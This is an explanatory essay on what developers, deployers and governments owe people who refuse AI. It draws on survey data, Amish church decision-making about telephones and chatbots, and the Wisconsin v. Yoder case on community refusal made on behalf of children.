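# Should aligned AI systems respect people who choose to live without them?

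## What it means to refuse AI, and who could owe what

Some people do not want artificial intelligence (AI) in their lives. They do not ask chatbots for advice, and many would also rather not have software judge their job applications, answer their calls or learn from what they have written. Refusal here means deliberately choosing not to use AI or be subject to it. It raises the question of what, if anything, developers (the companies that build AI systems), deployers (the employers, shops and public offices that use them) and governments owe a person who refuses. It also raises the question of how the systems themselves should behave. Developers try to build aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts on the intentions and values it exists to serve. Whose values those are, and whether they include the wishes of people who want nothing to do with AI, is open to dispute.

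A bookkeeper who has never used a chatbot could still encounter three AI systems in an ordinary day without seeking any of them out. In the morning she applies for a job, and the employer's software scores her application before any recruiter reads it. At noon she calls her insurer about a bill, and a synthetic voice answers and tries to settle the matter without a human. In the evening she joins a video meeting of her housing association, where the chair has switched on a tool that records everyone and drafts the minutes. Each is a case of AI mediation, in which an AI system stands between a person and something she needs or does, and advises, decides, communicates or sorts on someone's behalf.

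### Four positions a refuser can be in

The bookkeeper is, first, a non-user. Most surveys measure this position, and it is the only one she controls by herself, because she only has to avoid using the tools.

When the employer's software scores her application, she is the subject of a decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) lists job interviews and credit among the opportunities that algorithms now determine access to. A low score may end her application. She may also never learn that software produced the score, which would make its use hard to refuse.

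On the phone and in the meeting, she is a third party whom an AI system contacts or records while acting on the instructions of a principal, here the insurer or the chair of the housing association. Each encounter may be trivial, but there are many of them. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 18% of US adults have a doorbell that uses AI, for instance to recognize a person at the door, so even visiting a neighbor can put a refuser in this position. The phone call is a borderline case because she tells the synthetic voice what she wants, which makes her a user for a few minutes without having chosen to be.

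Finally, she may be a source of training data, if a developer's collection of web text includes the advice on tax forms that she posted to a forum years ago. Refusal tends to come late in this case, because the developer may have copied the text long before she thought to object. Removing one person's contribution from a finished model is difficult. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study with 15 queer artists, has this complaint as its title. Only one of the 15 made a living primarily from art, so lost income is unlikely to be the only reason for it. More broadly, 77% of adults in Great Britain in June 2026 named the use of personal data without consent as a negative impact of AI (Office for National Statistics, 2026), though that covers much more than training.

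Only the non-user can refuse alone. In the other positions, refusal is a request that somebody else has to grant.

### Five duties and who could bear them

What might she ask for? The table lists five possible duties, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Duty | What it would have required that day | Who could bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | The chair keeps the recorder off; the insurer's system does not call her back | Deployer; the AI system, once she objects; the developer, for training data |
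| Tell them AI is involved | The job advertisement mentions the scoring; the voice identifies itself as synthetic | AI system and deployer; the developer, through default settings; the state, by requiring notice |
| Offer a human alternative | A recruiter reads the application; a clerk takes the call | Deployer; the state, in its own offices or by law |
| Do not penalize the refusal | The clerk's line carries no surcharge; asking for a recruiter does not hurt her chances | Deployer; the state, by forbidding penalties |
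| Keep a life without AI workable | Enough employers, insurers and offices do all this that she can earn a living and pay her bills | Mainly the state |

Leaving someone alone usually requires only that the deployer hold back, and notifying them that AI is in use takes a sentence. Offering a human alternative is more demanding, because the deployer has to pay staff. If penalties are also banned, the deployer can't recover those wages by charging people who refuse AI a fee, or save on staff by making them queue for two hours. Training data is an exception, because leaving a person alone could then mean searching an enormous collection for her work or retraining a model without it.

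Notice alone may achieve little. If the advertisement discloses the scoring and the bookkeeper's only other option is not to apply, she has learned something but gained no real choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a related problem. It draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of "opting", which means making a choice that transforms the person who makes it, cannot be reversed, and stays in the shadow of the alternatives it closed off. An illusion of opting arises when people seem to face such a meaningful choice while their capacity to make it weakens. The paper holds that the disadvantaged are least able to absorb the harm when an AI-mediated path leads them wrong, and it calls for repair of the alternatives they lost, which goes well beyond disclosure.

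*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) points out that a hospital offering a human alternative to diagnosis with machine learning would have to run two systems side by side, which would probably be expensive. The article is arguing against a strong right to refuse, which covers any involvement of AI. A weak right covers only decisions that AI makes entirely by itself.

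The parties that might owe these duties can do different things. An AI system can identify itself, end a call when the other person objects, or pass the caller to a clerk, but it cannot hire the clerk. Its share of the duties is therefore limited to how it behaves. Developers build in that behavior, deployers can support or frustrate it, and we can discuss it without deciding whether a machine can have obligations. Developers are further removed from the bookkeeper than the insurer is, but their default settings reach every insurer that buys the product. The insurer, as the deployer, has the most direct responsibility because it chose to put AI between itself and her, and it collects the savings.

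Any duty to keep a life without AI workable has to fall on someone who can act on the whole market, which in practice means the state. No single deployer can make such a life impossible. If one insurer closes its telephone desk, a customer who refuses AI can go to a competitor. If every insurer does the same, she has nowhere to go, even though each company has made only a small and perhaps sensible change.

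### Negative rights, positive rights and who is refusing

The table is based on the older distinction between negative and positive rights. A negative right obliges others to leave a person alone, while a positive right obliges them to provide something, such as a staffed counter. Someone can consistently hold that the chair must switch off the recorder when the bookkeeper asks, but that the insurer doesn't have to employ a clerk for her.

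Legal scholars have met the same difficulty with the internet. Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025) propose that digital autonomy requires protection for both using and not using the internet, but they expect a separate human right to "digital non-use" to face significant challenges in highly digitalized societies. *Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet* considers a right to stay offline without social, economic or political exclusion. Honoring that right would require more than the non-interference that a negative right demands. People who stay offline still have to bank and file taxes, so somebody would have to keep offering those services in person.

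Refusal also differs from exclusion, which is the lack of access or skill. The difference matters because a free course in using chatbots helps someone who feels shut out but pesters someone who has decided against them. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, 373 of whom had not used a generative AI chatbot in the previous twelve months. About 40% of these non-users cited competence barriers as a key obstacle, which is closer to exclusion than to refusal. Respondents volunteered through social media, messaging apps and news outlets, so the share may differ in Italy as a whole. The non-users were also older (41% were 65 or over, against 16% of users) and less educated (46% had no degree, against 27%). It is easy to mistake exclusion for refusal in such a group, and one person can experience both.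 However, a deployer that offers a human alternative, such as a clerk on the telephone, does not have to tell refusal from exclusion, because the clerk can serve people in either situation.

A refusal may also come from a community rather than from one person speaking for herself, like the bookkeeper who declines a recording. When a congregation decides that its members will not use AI, some of them may have argued against the decision, and the children had no part in it. Respecting the community's choice can then conflict with respecting a member's, so an outsider who wants to honor the refusal first has to ask who is refusing.

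### How many people avoid AI, and why

Surveys rarely ask people directly whether they refuse AI. The closest question comes from a Danish survey by the foundation TrygFonden, in which 34% of respondents said they will try as far as possible to keep AI out of their own lives, 11 percentage points more than in 2024 (Calvert, 2026). Calvert's headline, *Hver tredje dansker nægter at bruge AI* ("Every third Dane refuses to use AI"), overstates the finding, since "as far as possible" leaves room for some use. Politiken's *Danskernes forventninger til ai er styrtdykket på bare to år* (2026) describes a TrygFonden poll of just under 2,000 Danes, probably the same one, in which the share expecting AI to benefit people like themselves fell from about half to a third in two years.

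Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults a narrower question between February 17 and 23, 2026, which was whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". In response, 51% said no, with a margin of error of 1.6 points for the full sample. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* that 67% of the non-users thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, and 40% thought it not at all likely. These groups make up about a third and a fifth of all US adults.

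People who avoid chatbots may still encounter AI elsewhere, though. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least a fifth of non-users must read these summaries. The survey also can't identify people who have no contact with AI, because when Pew asked how often people interact with it, the lowest answer available was "less often" than several times a week.

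*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults from June 12 to 15, 2026. The survey found that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use (summarized in King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). This figure includes people who use AI and think well of it, so it is not a count of refusers. More telling for the bookkeeper is that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

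These measures capture different groups of people. In the US, 77% of those 65 and older never use chatbots, compared with 34% of adults under 30. In the UK, the youngest adults surveyed, Generation Z, are more likely than millennials or baby boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use. Avoidance therefore cannot be just a habit of older people that will disappear with time. Levels also vary by country. CVVM's *Umělá inteligence (AI)* (2026) found in March and April that 27% of people in the Czech Republic never use AI tools.

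Pew asked its 2,502 non-users how much each of five reasons explained why they did not use chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, and distrust of the chatbots' accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use them was a major reason for 29%, and fear of other people's judgment for 3%. In the British survey, concern about privacy, security and compliance was the most common reason for limiting use (29%), followed by a preference for one's current way of working (22%).

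None of Pew's five options mentions a moral objection, so its figures cannot show how common such objections are. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), which covers scientists who program, reports ethical objections from non-adopters, with 25 responses about the environment and 24 about the practices of AI companies or how models are made. These are small numbers from one profession, but making chatbots more accurate will not win over people who object for these reasons.

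### Reasons for and against respecting refusal

The argument from autonomy is that people are entitled to run their lives by their own means. Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, fears that people who depended fully on AI could still choose goals but could no longer pursue them without help. The argument from conscience is that someone who believes AI rests on a wrong, such as the taking of artists' work, should not have to take part in it. The argument from toleration depends less on the refuser's reasons, because a free society puts up with ways of life that most of its members consider mistaken.

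One reason against accommodating people who refuse AI is that other customers, taxpayers or patients pay for every parallel service that a few people need. Refusal can also harm dependants, as when a parent turns down an AI-assisted diagnosis for a child who has no say. And it can harm the refuser, who may lose work, money or health by doing without a tool that others benefit from.

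## How Amish churches decide on technology, and what they are deciding about AI

When the Amish refuse a technology, the congregation usually makes that decision, not the individual. The Amish are a Christian group, recognizable by their plain dress and horse-drawn buggies, with roots in the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe. About 400,000 of them live in North America, mostly in the rural United States. They have no common list of forbidden machines, though outsiders often assume that they reject modern technology altogether. Each congregation makes its own rules, and many have allowed telephones or power tools under conditions. In 2026, a few members of these congregations turned out to be using chatbots.

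### How a church district decides

The historian Steven Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) describes how Amish churches decide on technology. The basic unit is the church district, a congregation of roughly 16 to 20 households, typically with a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. No national body has authority over it. Its members follow the Ordnung, a nearly always unwritten set of rules about dress, work, technology and much else. A rare written example comes from a settlement of fewer than a dozen households in Stevensville, Montana. According to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* (2024), this church permits word processors without an internet connection, basic cell phones where work requires them, and electricity in the home, which most Amish churches do not allow.

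A change often begins when a member, without asking permission, starts using something that the Ordnung doesn't clearly cover. The neighbors notice and talk it over. They compare it with older customs, consider whether people need it to make a living, and look at what nearby districts allow. This stage can last for months or years.

The formal stage comes twice a year, when members review the Ordnung before communion. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, although only men serve as leaders. The bishop cannot decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change by keeping it off the agenda or help it along by ignoring it. Those who want the change always bear the burden of proof. Over time the church may accept the trial or ask the people who pushed the boundary to pull back. Children have no vote, though the rules bind them too. The US Supreme Court dealt with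 a related conflict over Amish schooling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

In practice, the burden of proof on new devices is fairly light, because the review before communion mostly reaffirms old customs. A device that no custom covers can spread for a while without a vote. Even an established rule can leave gaps. A district may reaffirm its ban on telephones in the home without settling how far from the house a shared phone has to stand. Nolt sees considerable room for experiment in such gaps, and chatbots probably fall into one, since no Amish custom covers them.

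Much of the guidance never enters the Ordnung. The media scholar Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, draws on three years of study and interviews with about 30 influential Amish people. She found that ministers and other leaders shape the use of technology largely through conversation. They teach what counts as proper use and point to how the community handled earlier devices.

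### What members ask about a technology

Amish churches judge a technology mainly by its effect on relations among people. Members ask whether it will pull families apart or weaken their ties to the community. They also ask whether it will let a person manage without others, which Nolt calls the primary danger they see in technology, though most buyers would count it as a benefit. In the standard example, the car, one Amish publication says that using one is hardly wrong in itself, but that the free use of cars sends family members off in all directions. Another reason, according to a bishop, is that a horse gets tired and its driver has to stop. Electricity from the public grid raises a similar worry, because a socket in every room makes it easy for a household to plug in any device before considering whether they want it. Members therefore prefer to decide on the device first and then find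 a way to power it, such as batteries for a clock or propane for a refrigerator.

A church has two ways to permit some use of a technology without accepting all of it. One is to allow access without ownership. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. This deliberately keeps people dependent on somebody else. The same approach extends to business partnerships. If a non-Amish partner holds 51% of a company, the company may operate well outside the Ordnung, because the Amish partner has given up control.

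The other tool is to vary the rules by place. Schools are the most restricted, and most have little beyond a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Homes come next, partly because children grow up there and the congregation worships there. Rules are looser in barns and shops and loosest at distant construction sites, so a contractor building houses for outsiders might use equipment that his church forbids in a workshop at home. Television is one of the few technologies banned everywhere.

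### The telephone as the model case

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines led to several conflicts, and in 1910 the households disconnected their service together. The church had concluded that a telephone removes dress, body language and silence from a conversation. Members still found calls useful, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Anyone could make a call, but they had to walk to the booth and perhaps wait for a neighbor to finish. Business owners later moved phones closer to their shops, though some continued to accept limits that competitors would not. Nolt mentions advertisements that list the best time to call as 6:30 to 7:00 a.m., when the owner stands by an outdoor phone.

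Amish building contractors began using cell phones in the early 1990s because they worked on new houses that had no landlines yet. Churches already allowed business telephones, so cell phones seemed a small step, and one Amish man called them "okay 2.0". But the permission given to these simple phones came to cover devices with texting, cameras and, especially after 2007, fast internet access, even though the internet was already taboo in many churches. Supporters said cell phones were like the landlines that churches had accepted, since people used them for business, away from home, and could share them on a building site. Critics replied that the internet connection made this resemblance superficial.

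In 2014, Amish parents in Lancaster asked a businessman to speak to their teenagers about the hazards of cell phones. The businessman, who had given up his own, talked about pornography and social media, but he argued that the more basic problem was that individuals cannot consistently make good choices without the church's help. A phone that fits in a pocket hides those choices from other members, so they cannot discuss them.

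Some districts settled on a device that connects an ordinary telephone to the cellular network. Nolt found it in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, where members gave up their cell phones in exchange. Ems describes a version called the "black-box phone" in a settlement that sent out roughly 100 construction crews a day. It drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and one prototype sat in a plywood box. The crew shared it, everyone nearby could hear the call, and it could not send texts or reach the internet. It was also deliberately awkward to carry. These churches had begun to treat telephones and the internet as separate questions, so they could keep calls and still refuse texting and the internet.

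The black box did not end disagreement among the Amish about phones. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, cell phones had been fairly common for at least a decade by 2015. Members of the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York would not speak into a phone themselves, so they asked neighbors to make calls for them.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

Holmes County, Ohio, has a higher concentration of Amish people than any other US county. In the New York Magazine article *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), Erik German describes visiting the Wengerd family there. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, took part in his congregation's decisions to ban smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes and internet access through a religious filter. He has also used ChatGPT to help write a valentine to his wife, who guessed that he'd had help because it didn't sound like him.

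Most of the chatbot uses in German's article are for business, as the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré recounts in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. Amish men use chatbots to write emails, draft contracts and create spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, though he was talking about digital technology in general. None of the people German spoke to uses a smartphone, and they go online almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, who is 19, sees an advantage in not being able to lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.

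Lewis Wengerd, 21, had no good access to a computer when his employer, a concrete contractor, asked him to research an excavating machine. So he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, a number where OpenAI's chatbot answers questions aloud.

How common is this? Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, gave German two estimates, from which Erik Wesner works out a total in Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. The settlement has around 40,000 Amish people. Yoder thinks that fewer than half have access to the web, which leaves fewer than 20,000. He also thinks that fewer than 10% of those with access have tried generative AI, which leaves fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5% of the settlement:

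40,000 × ½ × 10% = 2,000 at most

The result depends on two guesses by one expert. It counts people who have ever tried AI, so the number of regular users must be lower. But Wesner is unsure whether the estimates include Amish youth, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than their parents do. The 40,000 also include small children, so a direct comparison with other Americans is misleading. Still, about half of US adults use chatbots, and children alone can't explain so wide a gap. The users German met were largely members of one extended family, and an Amish reader who commented on Wesner's post had never heard of the phone number.

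The Wengerds' congregation has ruled on phones, social media and the internet, and its members gained access to chatbots in ways those rules allow. Wesner describes AI as the latest technology that Amish people will have to decide how to handle. For now, AI in Holmes County looks like one of the tolerated trials that Nolt describes, and a church could still end it.

AI may not pass the usual test. A chatbot lets someone write a letter or research a purchase without asking anyone, and that kind of independence worries Amish churches. Without one, Lewis Wengerd might have called a dealer or another contractor. The case for allowing AI is that it may help small Amish firms survive, and those firms hold communities together. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who sells simple computers to Amish and Mennonite businesses, gives a similar reason for his machines in The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman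 started a computer service for the Amish* (2026). He would rather see his people in their own shops than working all day in big factories, where he fears outside influence, and he finds it increasingly hard to run a business without being connected.

### What other Anabaptists say about AI

Mennonites and the Brethren in Christ are also Anabaptists, but most of them drive cars and use computers. Since they have already accepted the devices, their debate is about AI itself.

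In an introduction in Shalom! (2026), a Brethren in Christ magazine, the editor writes that AI is here to stay and that the challenge is to use it wisely. The editor had asked ChatGPT to describe the magazine. Jerrell Williams, a Mennonite pastor in Kansas, is more guarded, writing in *Should the church embrace AI?* that church is not about efficiency and that Christians should worry if AI replaces the people who do the church's work. In a reader's reply, *Artificial and authentic*, Nester-Detweiler accepts this concern but argues that AI could also help a congregation hear people it has neglected.

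The most detailed case against casual use of AI comes from Josh Garber, who worked on the website of the Mennonite Central Committee, a relief organization, and helped write its AI policy. The policy permits AI where its use fits the organization's values. In *Five things Friday roundup*, Garber objects that generative AI rests on stolen work, that its data centers burden the poor, and that it changes how its users think. He also warns that AI images in a sermon or flyer can drive away members who object, while leaving AI out has no negative effect. That last claim seems too strong, because he acknowledges that AI offers hope to small churches with little money and few volunteers.

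One of his examples shows how little a church rule can control. Technology companies likely trained their models on the *More-With-Less* cookbook, which Doris Janzen Longacre wrote with the Mennonite Central Committee about fifty years ago. An Ordnung binds only church members, not the developers and employers whose AI affects them. In The Record, a student at Goshen College, a Mennonite school in Indiana, asks for broader protection, arguing that nobody should be able to force a person to use AI, especially without their knowledge, just as nobody can force the writer to serve in the military. The comparison is a stretch, since using AI rarely requires as much of a person as fighting a war does. But it rests on the argument from conscience, and it places the duty on the institutions around the refuser rather than on the refuser's church.

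### What this means for the design of AI products

The black-box phone worked because someone could build a telephone without the internet. Hoover's computer follows the same principle. It has word-processing, spreadsheet, drawing and accounting programs, but no internet, email, music or games, and the user cannot add anything. Hoover wanted every unit to be identical, because 50 ordinary home computers would soon become 50 different systems. He guesses he sells about 400 a year.

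AI seems to be partly available in such a limited form. In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman describes trying NotebookLM, a Google system that answers from documents the user supplies. He gave it papers about social media and asked whether snakes are amphibians, and it declined to answer because the papers didn't cover biology. A shop could use a tool like this to search its own manuals without also getting a system that gives advice on everything else.

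Keeping the tool that way is harder, because NotebookLM runs on Google's computers and a company can change an online service without its users doing anything. The phone line, for example, gave callers 15 free minutes a month at its launch, according to Fortune (2024), and now gives them 30, according to OpenAI's help page *1-800-ChatGPT*. Probably nobody will mind the extra minutes, but cell phones became a problem for Amish churches through additions that each looked like an improvement. A church that approves an AI product needs some assurance that it will stay the same until the next review, or at least that the church will be told when it changes. Developers could provide this by offering a fixed version with new functions switched off until the customer asks for them.

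Hoover acknowledges that some communities banned his machine for coming too close to an ordinary computer. More often, communities adopted it, grew dissatisfied with its limits, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world." He expects a big split among the Lancaster Amish over smartphones. This is one seller's account, partly about former customers and competitors, but it suggests that restrictions in a product last only as long as the buyers want them.

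The second consideration is whether other members can see the use. In *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of Ems's book in Anabaptist World, the historian David Weaver-Zercher points out that other members will soon find out about a forbidden car, whereas a smartphone is easy to hide. AI is even easier to hide, because the text it produces may be the only trace. Daniel Wengerd's wife realized he had used AI for his valentine only because she knew how he writes. A shared account on an office computer would be closer to the black-box phone, because everyone in the business could read its history.

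The same history that helps a work crew keep one another honest would also let a controlling husband or minister watch someone who needs advice in private. Hoover coauthored a book on how Plain communities, such as the Amish and Old Order Mennonites, respond to family abuse, and a victim of abuse may have good reason to ask for help privately. Developers should make shared visibility an option that every user of the account knows about, and should not give a group's leaders access to its members' private conversations.

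The phone line raises both issues. It is limited to voice and a fixed number of minutes, but a caller can ask it about nearly anything. Someone who hears Lewis Wengerd's half of the conversation may not realize he is talking to an AI. When a church accepted flip phones years ago, it was accepting calls to people. The line made a chatbot available on all of those phones without anyone buying a new device or raising the matter before communion.

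In his case, the line probably doesn't get around the church's rule. He called because he had no computer at hand, and Daniel Wengerd's congregation, which has similar rules on phones, permits filtered internet. The line gave him a more convenient way to reach something his community already tolerates. In a district that allows telephones but forbids the internet, the same call would give a caller much of what the church meant to keep out, even if it broke no rule.

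There is no sign that OpenAI designed the line with churches in mind. Sherwood News reported that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer at the launch, spoke of making ChatGPT accessible to as many people as possible, and that developers demonstrated it on flip phones and a rotary-dial telephone. OpenAI also doesn't intrude on anyone, because the caller has to dial. The voice says it is an AI assistant and warns that OpenAI may review the conversation, so it meets the duty to tell people that AI is involved. Asking callers what their church allows would be odd and rather insulting.

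OpenAI could still do more for people who want limits. Its help page directs callers who have used up their minutes to the ChatGPT app or website. This encourages people whose church bans smartphones to use one. OpenAI could simply let the call end instead. It could also let a phone's owner block the service on that number. A block that a church requested for all its members would be harder to justify, because some of them may not have agreed to it.

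### Is the method too slow for AI?

A church that reviews its rules twice a year may seem too slow for a technology that changes every month. The historian Dixie Dillon Lane discusses this worry in *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, a Front Porch Republic essay responding to the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. She admires how the Amish deliberate, but doubts that families or communities can weigh every new AI product. She thinks they face too many decisions with too little information, and she expects most people to give up.

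She proposes deciding about whole categories first. The Amish rejected owning and driving cars long ago, which left them free to consider when they might ride in one. A school could likewise decide whether AI belongs in its teaching at all, and only then discuss exceptions. It would no longer need to debate each new product, because the general rule would apply until someone made a case for an exception.

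The telephone history supports Lane up to a point. Once the Lancaster churches had ruled out phones in the home, they could take their time deciding about booths and business lines. But it also shows how a category can fail. Cell phones came in as a kind of telephone, and members had to reconsider them when they began to offer internet access. A rule about "chatbots" might fail in the same way if AI becomes part of ordinary email and accounting programs. A rule about what AI may do, such as a ban on its teaching children or counseling members, would probably last longer because it does not depend on the form of the product.

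Deciding slowly can also be an advantage. Jameson Wetmore, a researcher at Arizona State University whom UnHerd quotes, says that the Amish "use us as an experiment", watching what a technology does to their neighbors before deciding whether to adopt it. This works only if members can manage without the technology while they wait, and Ian Wengerd's remark about closing his business suggests that some cannot. It also requires that nothing irreversible happens before the church decides. Tolerated trials make this harder, because members may have built their businesses around AI by the time the church considers it.

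### Is selective use hypocritical?

Ethics Alarms' blog post *Amish Integrity?* (2026) responds more harshly to German's article. It argues that nobody can take seriously a sect that embraces AI while rejecting standard electricity, television and cars, because integrity requires consistent standards and the Amish seem to be making up their rules as they go along. A commenter adds that if you believe something is wrong, paying an outsider to do it for you is hardly better than doing it yourself. That objection would also count against access without ownership.

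As their publication on cars makes clear, the Amish object to what free use of a technology does to families, not to modern technology in itself, so neither criticism succeeds. A hired driver is not sinning on the passenger's behalf. Nolt argues that the distinction between use and ownership reflects a consistent aim of limiting individual autonomy. By that standard, a church can coherently forbid a television at home and allow a newer invention, the chatbot, in an office, though it could still be wrong about the chatbot.

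Secret use is harder to defend. Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their churches had a rule against it. She does not consider this hypocrisy, because her interviews with leaders suggested that members have some freedom to adapt tools to their work and values in conversation with family and church. In her book she also treats discreet use as a sign of respect for shared values. Weaver-Zercher doubts this, and compares it to being told that his son respects his rules because he breaks them only when his father isn't looking. Weaver-Zercher has the better argument where the rule is explicit, since hidden use is what the ministers feared from smartphones. On the available evidence, this criticism does not apply to the Wengerds, who described their chatbot use openly to a reporter and have phones of the kind their church allows.

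Developers and deployers can respect these distinctions without finding them persuasive. If Ian Wengerd's company uses a chatbot to answer customers, that shows what he accepts at work, but it gives a software company no reason to assume that his family wants AI at home or that an Amish school would welcome a chatbot as a tutor.

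## When a community refuses on behalf of its children and members

When a church district bans a technology, the ban also covers children, who had no vote, and adults who may now regret their baptism. Courts and philosophers have argued for decades over how far outsiders should respect such a refusal, mostly in disputes about schools. Schooling is a useful comparison for AI because both can bring outside knowledge and contacts into a child's life.

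### The decision in Wisconsin v. Yoder

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they turned 16. Three fathers in Green County, two Old Order Amish and one Conservative Amish Mennonite, stopped sending their children after eighth grade, at 14 or 15. Before the trial, their lawyer suggested an arrangement already used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home and kept a journal. The state superintendent rejected it as not "substantially equivalent" to local schooling. The county court then fined each father $5.

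The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the seven justices who took part, held that the constitutional protection of religious freedom prevents a state from forcing Amish parents to send their children to high school.

Burger first asked whether the refusal was really religious. Expert witnesses, whom the state did not contradict, testified that the Amish faith governs nearly all of Amish life. High school would take teenagers from the community at the age when they learn its work and prepare for baptism. The sociologist John Hostetler expected compulsory attendance to eventually destroy the Old Order Amish church community in the United States.

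Burger then asked whether the state had a strong enough reason to override the refusal. Wisconsin argued that education produces capable citizens and adults who can support themselves. Burger accepted both aims but thought one or two more years of school would do little for either. The Amish already accepted schooling through eighth grade and trained their teenagers on the farm. No Amish person in the county was known to have committed a crime, received public assistance or been unemployed.

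The reasoning protects fewer people than the result might suggest. Burger wrote that a way of life based on "purely secular considerations" does not qualify for an exemption, citing Henry David Thoreau, the writer who withdrew from society to Walden Pond. Parents who keep AI from their children because they object to how developers took artists' work would probably not qualify either. Burger also relied on three centuries of Amish history and doubted that many other groups could show as much. A religious commune founded last year to live without AI would have a much weaker case.

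Justice William O. Douglas objected to the remark about Thoreau. The Court had recently exempted men whose objections to military service were moral and partly political, and Douglas saw no reason to be stricter here. Whatever the Constitution requires, he seems right about what people owe one another. If conscience is a reason to accommodate someone who refuses AI, the depth of the conviction should matter more than whether it comes from scripture.

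### The children nobody asked

Douglas's larger disagreement was about the children. The majority had treated the case as a contest between parents and the state. Douglas argued that exempting the parents imposes their religious ideas on their children, so a court should first hear from any child mature enough to have a view. He warned that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might never get the chance without high school.

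Only one of the three children, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said her religion was her only reason for leaving school. Douglas therefore agreed with the Court about her father but dissented about the other two fathers, whose children had not testified. He wanted new hearings in their cases. He also pointed to a survey that had counted only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin, so asking all of them would have been feasible.

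Burger answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody had claimed the children wanted to stay in school. He expressly left open what should happen if a child did want to stay. Because the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the community's refusal when no child was known to disagree with it, the decision is a poor guide to cases where one does.

Hearing the child is a sound principle, but it requires more than Douglas acknowledged. He was satisfied by testimony that included a girl's one-word answers to a lawyer's questions at her father's trial. A teenager with doubts might well have given the same answers. To learn what she thinks, someone has to ask her in private, and she needs to know enough about the alternatives to have an opinion.

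### Does a child have a right to an open future?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave Douglas's worry its best-known form in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Some rights, such as choosing an occupation or a religion, are for adults to exercise, but other people can violate them while the person is still a child. A girl whose upbringing leaves her fit for only one career, for example, has lost that choice before she is old enough to make it. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust" because adults have to safeguard them for the person the child will become.

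On this view, the case against the Amish exemption rests on the interests of Amish children, and Burger assumed the point in dispute by judging schooling on how well it prepares a child for life in a separate farming community. The child is supposed to decide later whether to live in that community.

Read literally, Feinberg's principle would require parents to keep as many options open as possible, which no family can do. A child who practices violin for years has less time to swim, and one who grows up sampling every religion cannot also grow up immersed in one. Feinberg recognized part of this difficulty, which is that parents unavoidably shape the adult who will later judge their choices.

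A more defensible version requires only that a child reach adulthood healthy, able to read and reason, and aware of other ways to live, so that she could take up at least some of them. Eight grades of school and a trade may have met that standard in 1972. Justice Byron White joined the majority but found even this a close question. He thought some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and said the case would have been very different if the parents had refused all schooling.

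A young person raised without AI will start at a disadvantage if most employers outside the community come to expect experience with it. But she can probably learn to use a chatbot in a few weeks, whereas learning to read well takes years. A community that forbids AI and teaches its children thoroughly therefore leaves them more options than one that has AI do their reading for them. The ban would limit them more if schools and libraries outside the community stopped offering ways to learn without AI, because a young adult who wanted to catch up would then have nowhere to start.

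### Is it enough that members may leave?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas starts from adults' freedom to associate. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues that a community has authority over its members only because they go along with it. He concludes that outsiders should not interfere, even if the community's rules are illiberal, as long as members are free to leave. He adds that this freedom is worth something only if a wider society will take in those who leave.

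The community only has to let people leave, but everyone else has to do more. Someone who leaves a community without AI may have no online history and no experience with automated job applications, so an employer who screens applicants with software could unintentionally make the wider society less open to her.

In *Cultural Toleration* (1997), Kukathas accepts the harsh consequences of his view, allowing that a tolerant society may have to put up with groups that leave their children unschooled or deny them conventional medical care. He distrusts the alternative, in which a central authority decides which ways of life are acceptable. This worry is serious, but his theory has trouble with children. A six-year-old did not choose to join her community and cannot leave it, so her presence doesn't show that she accepts its rules.

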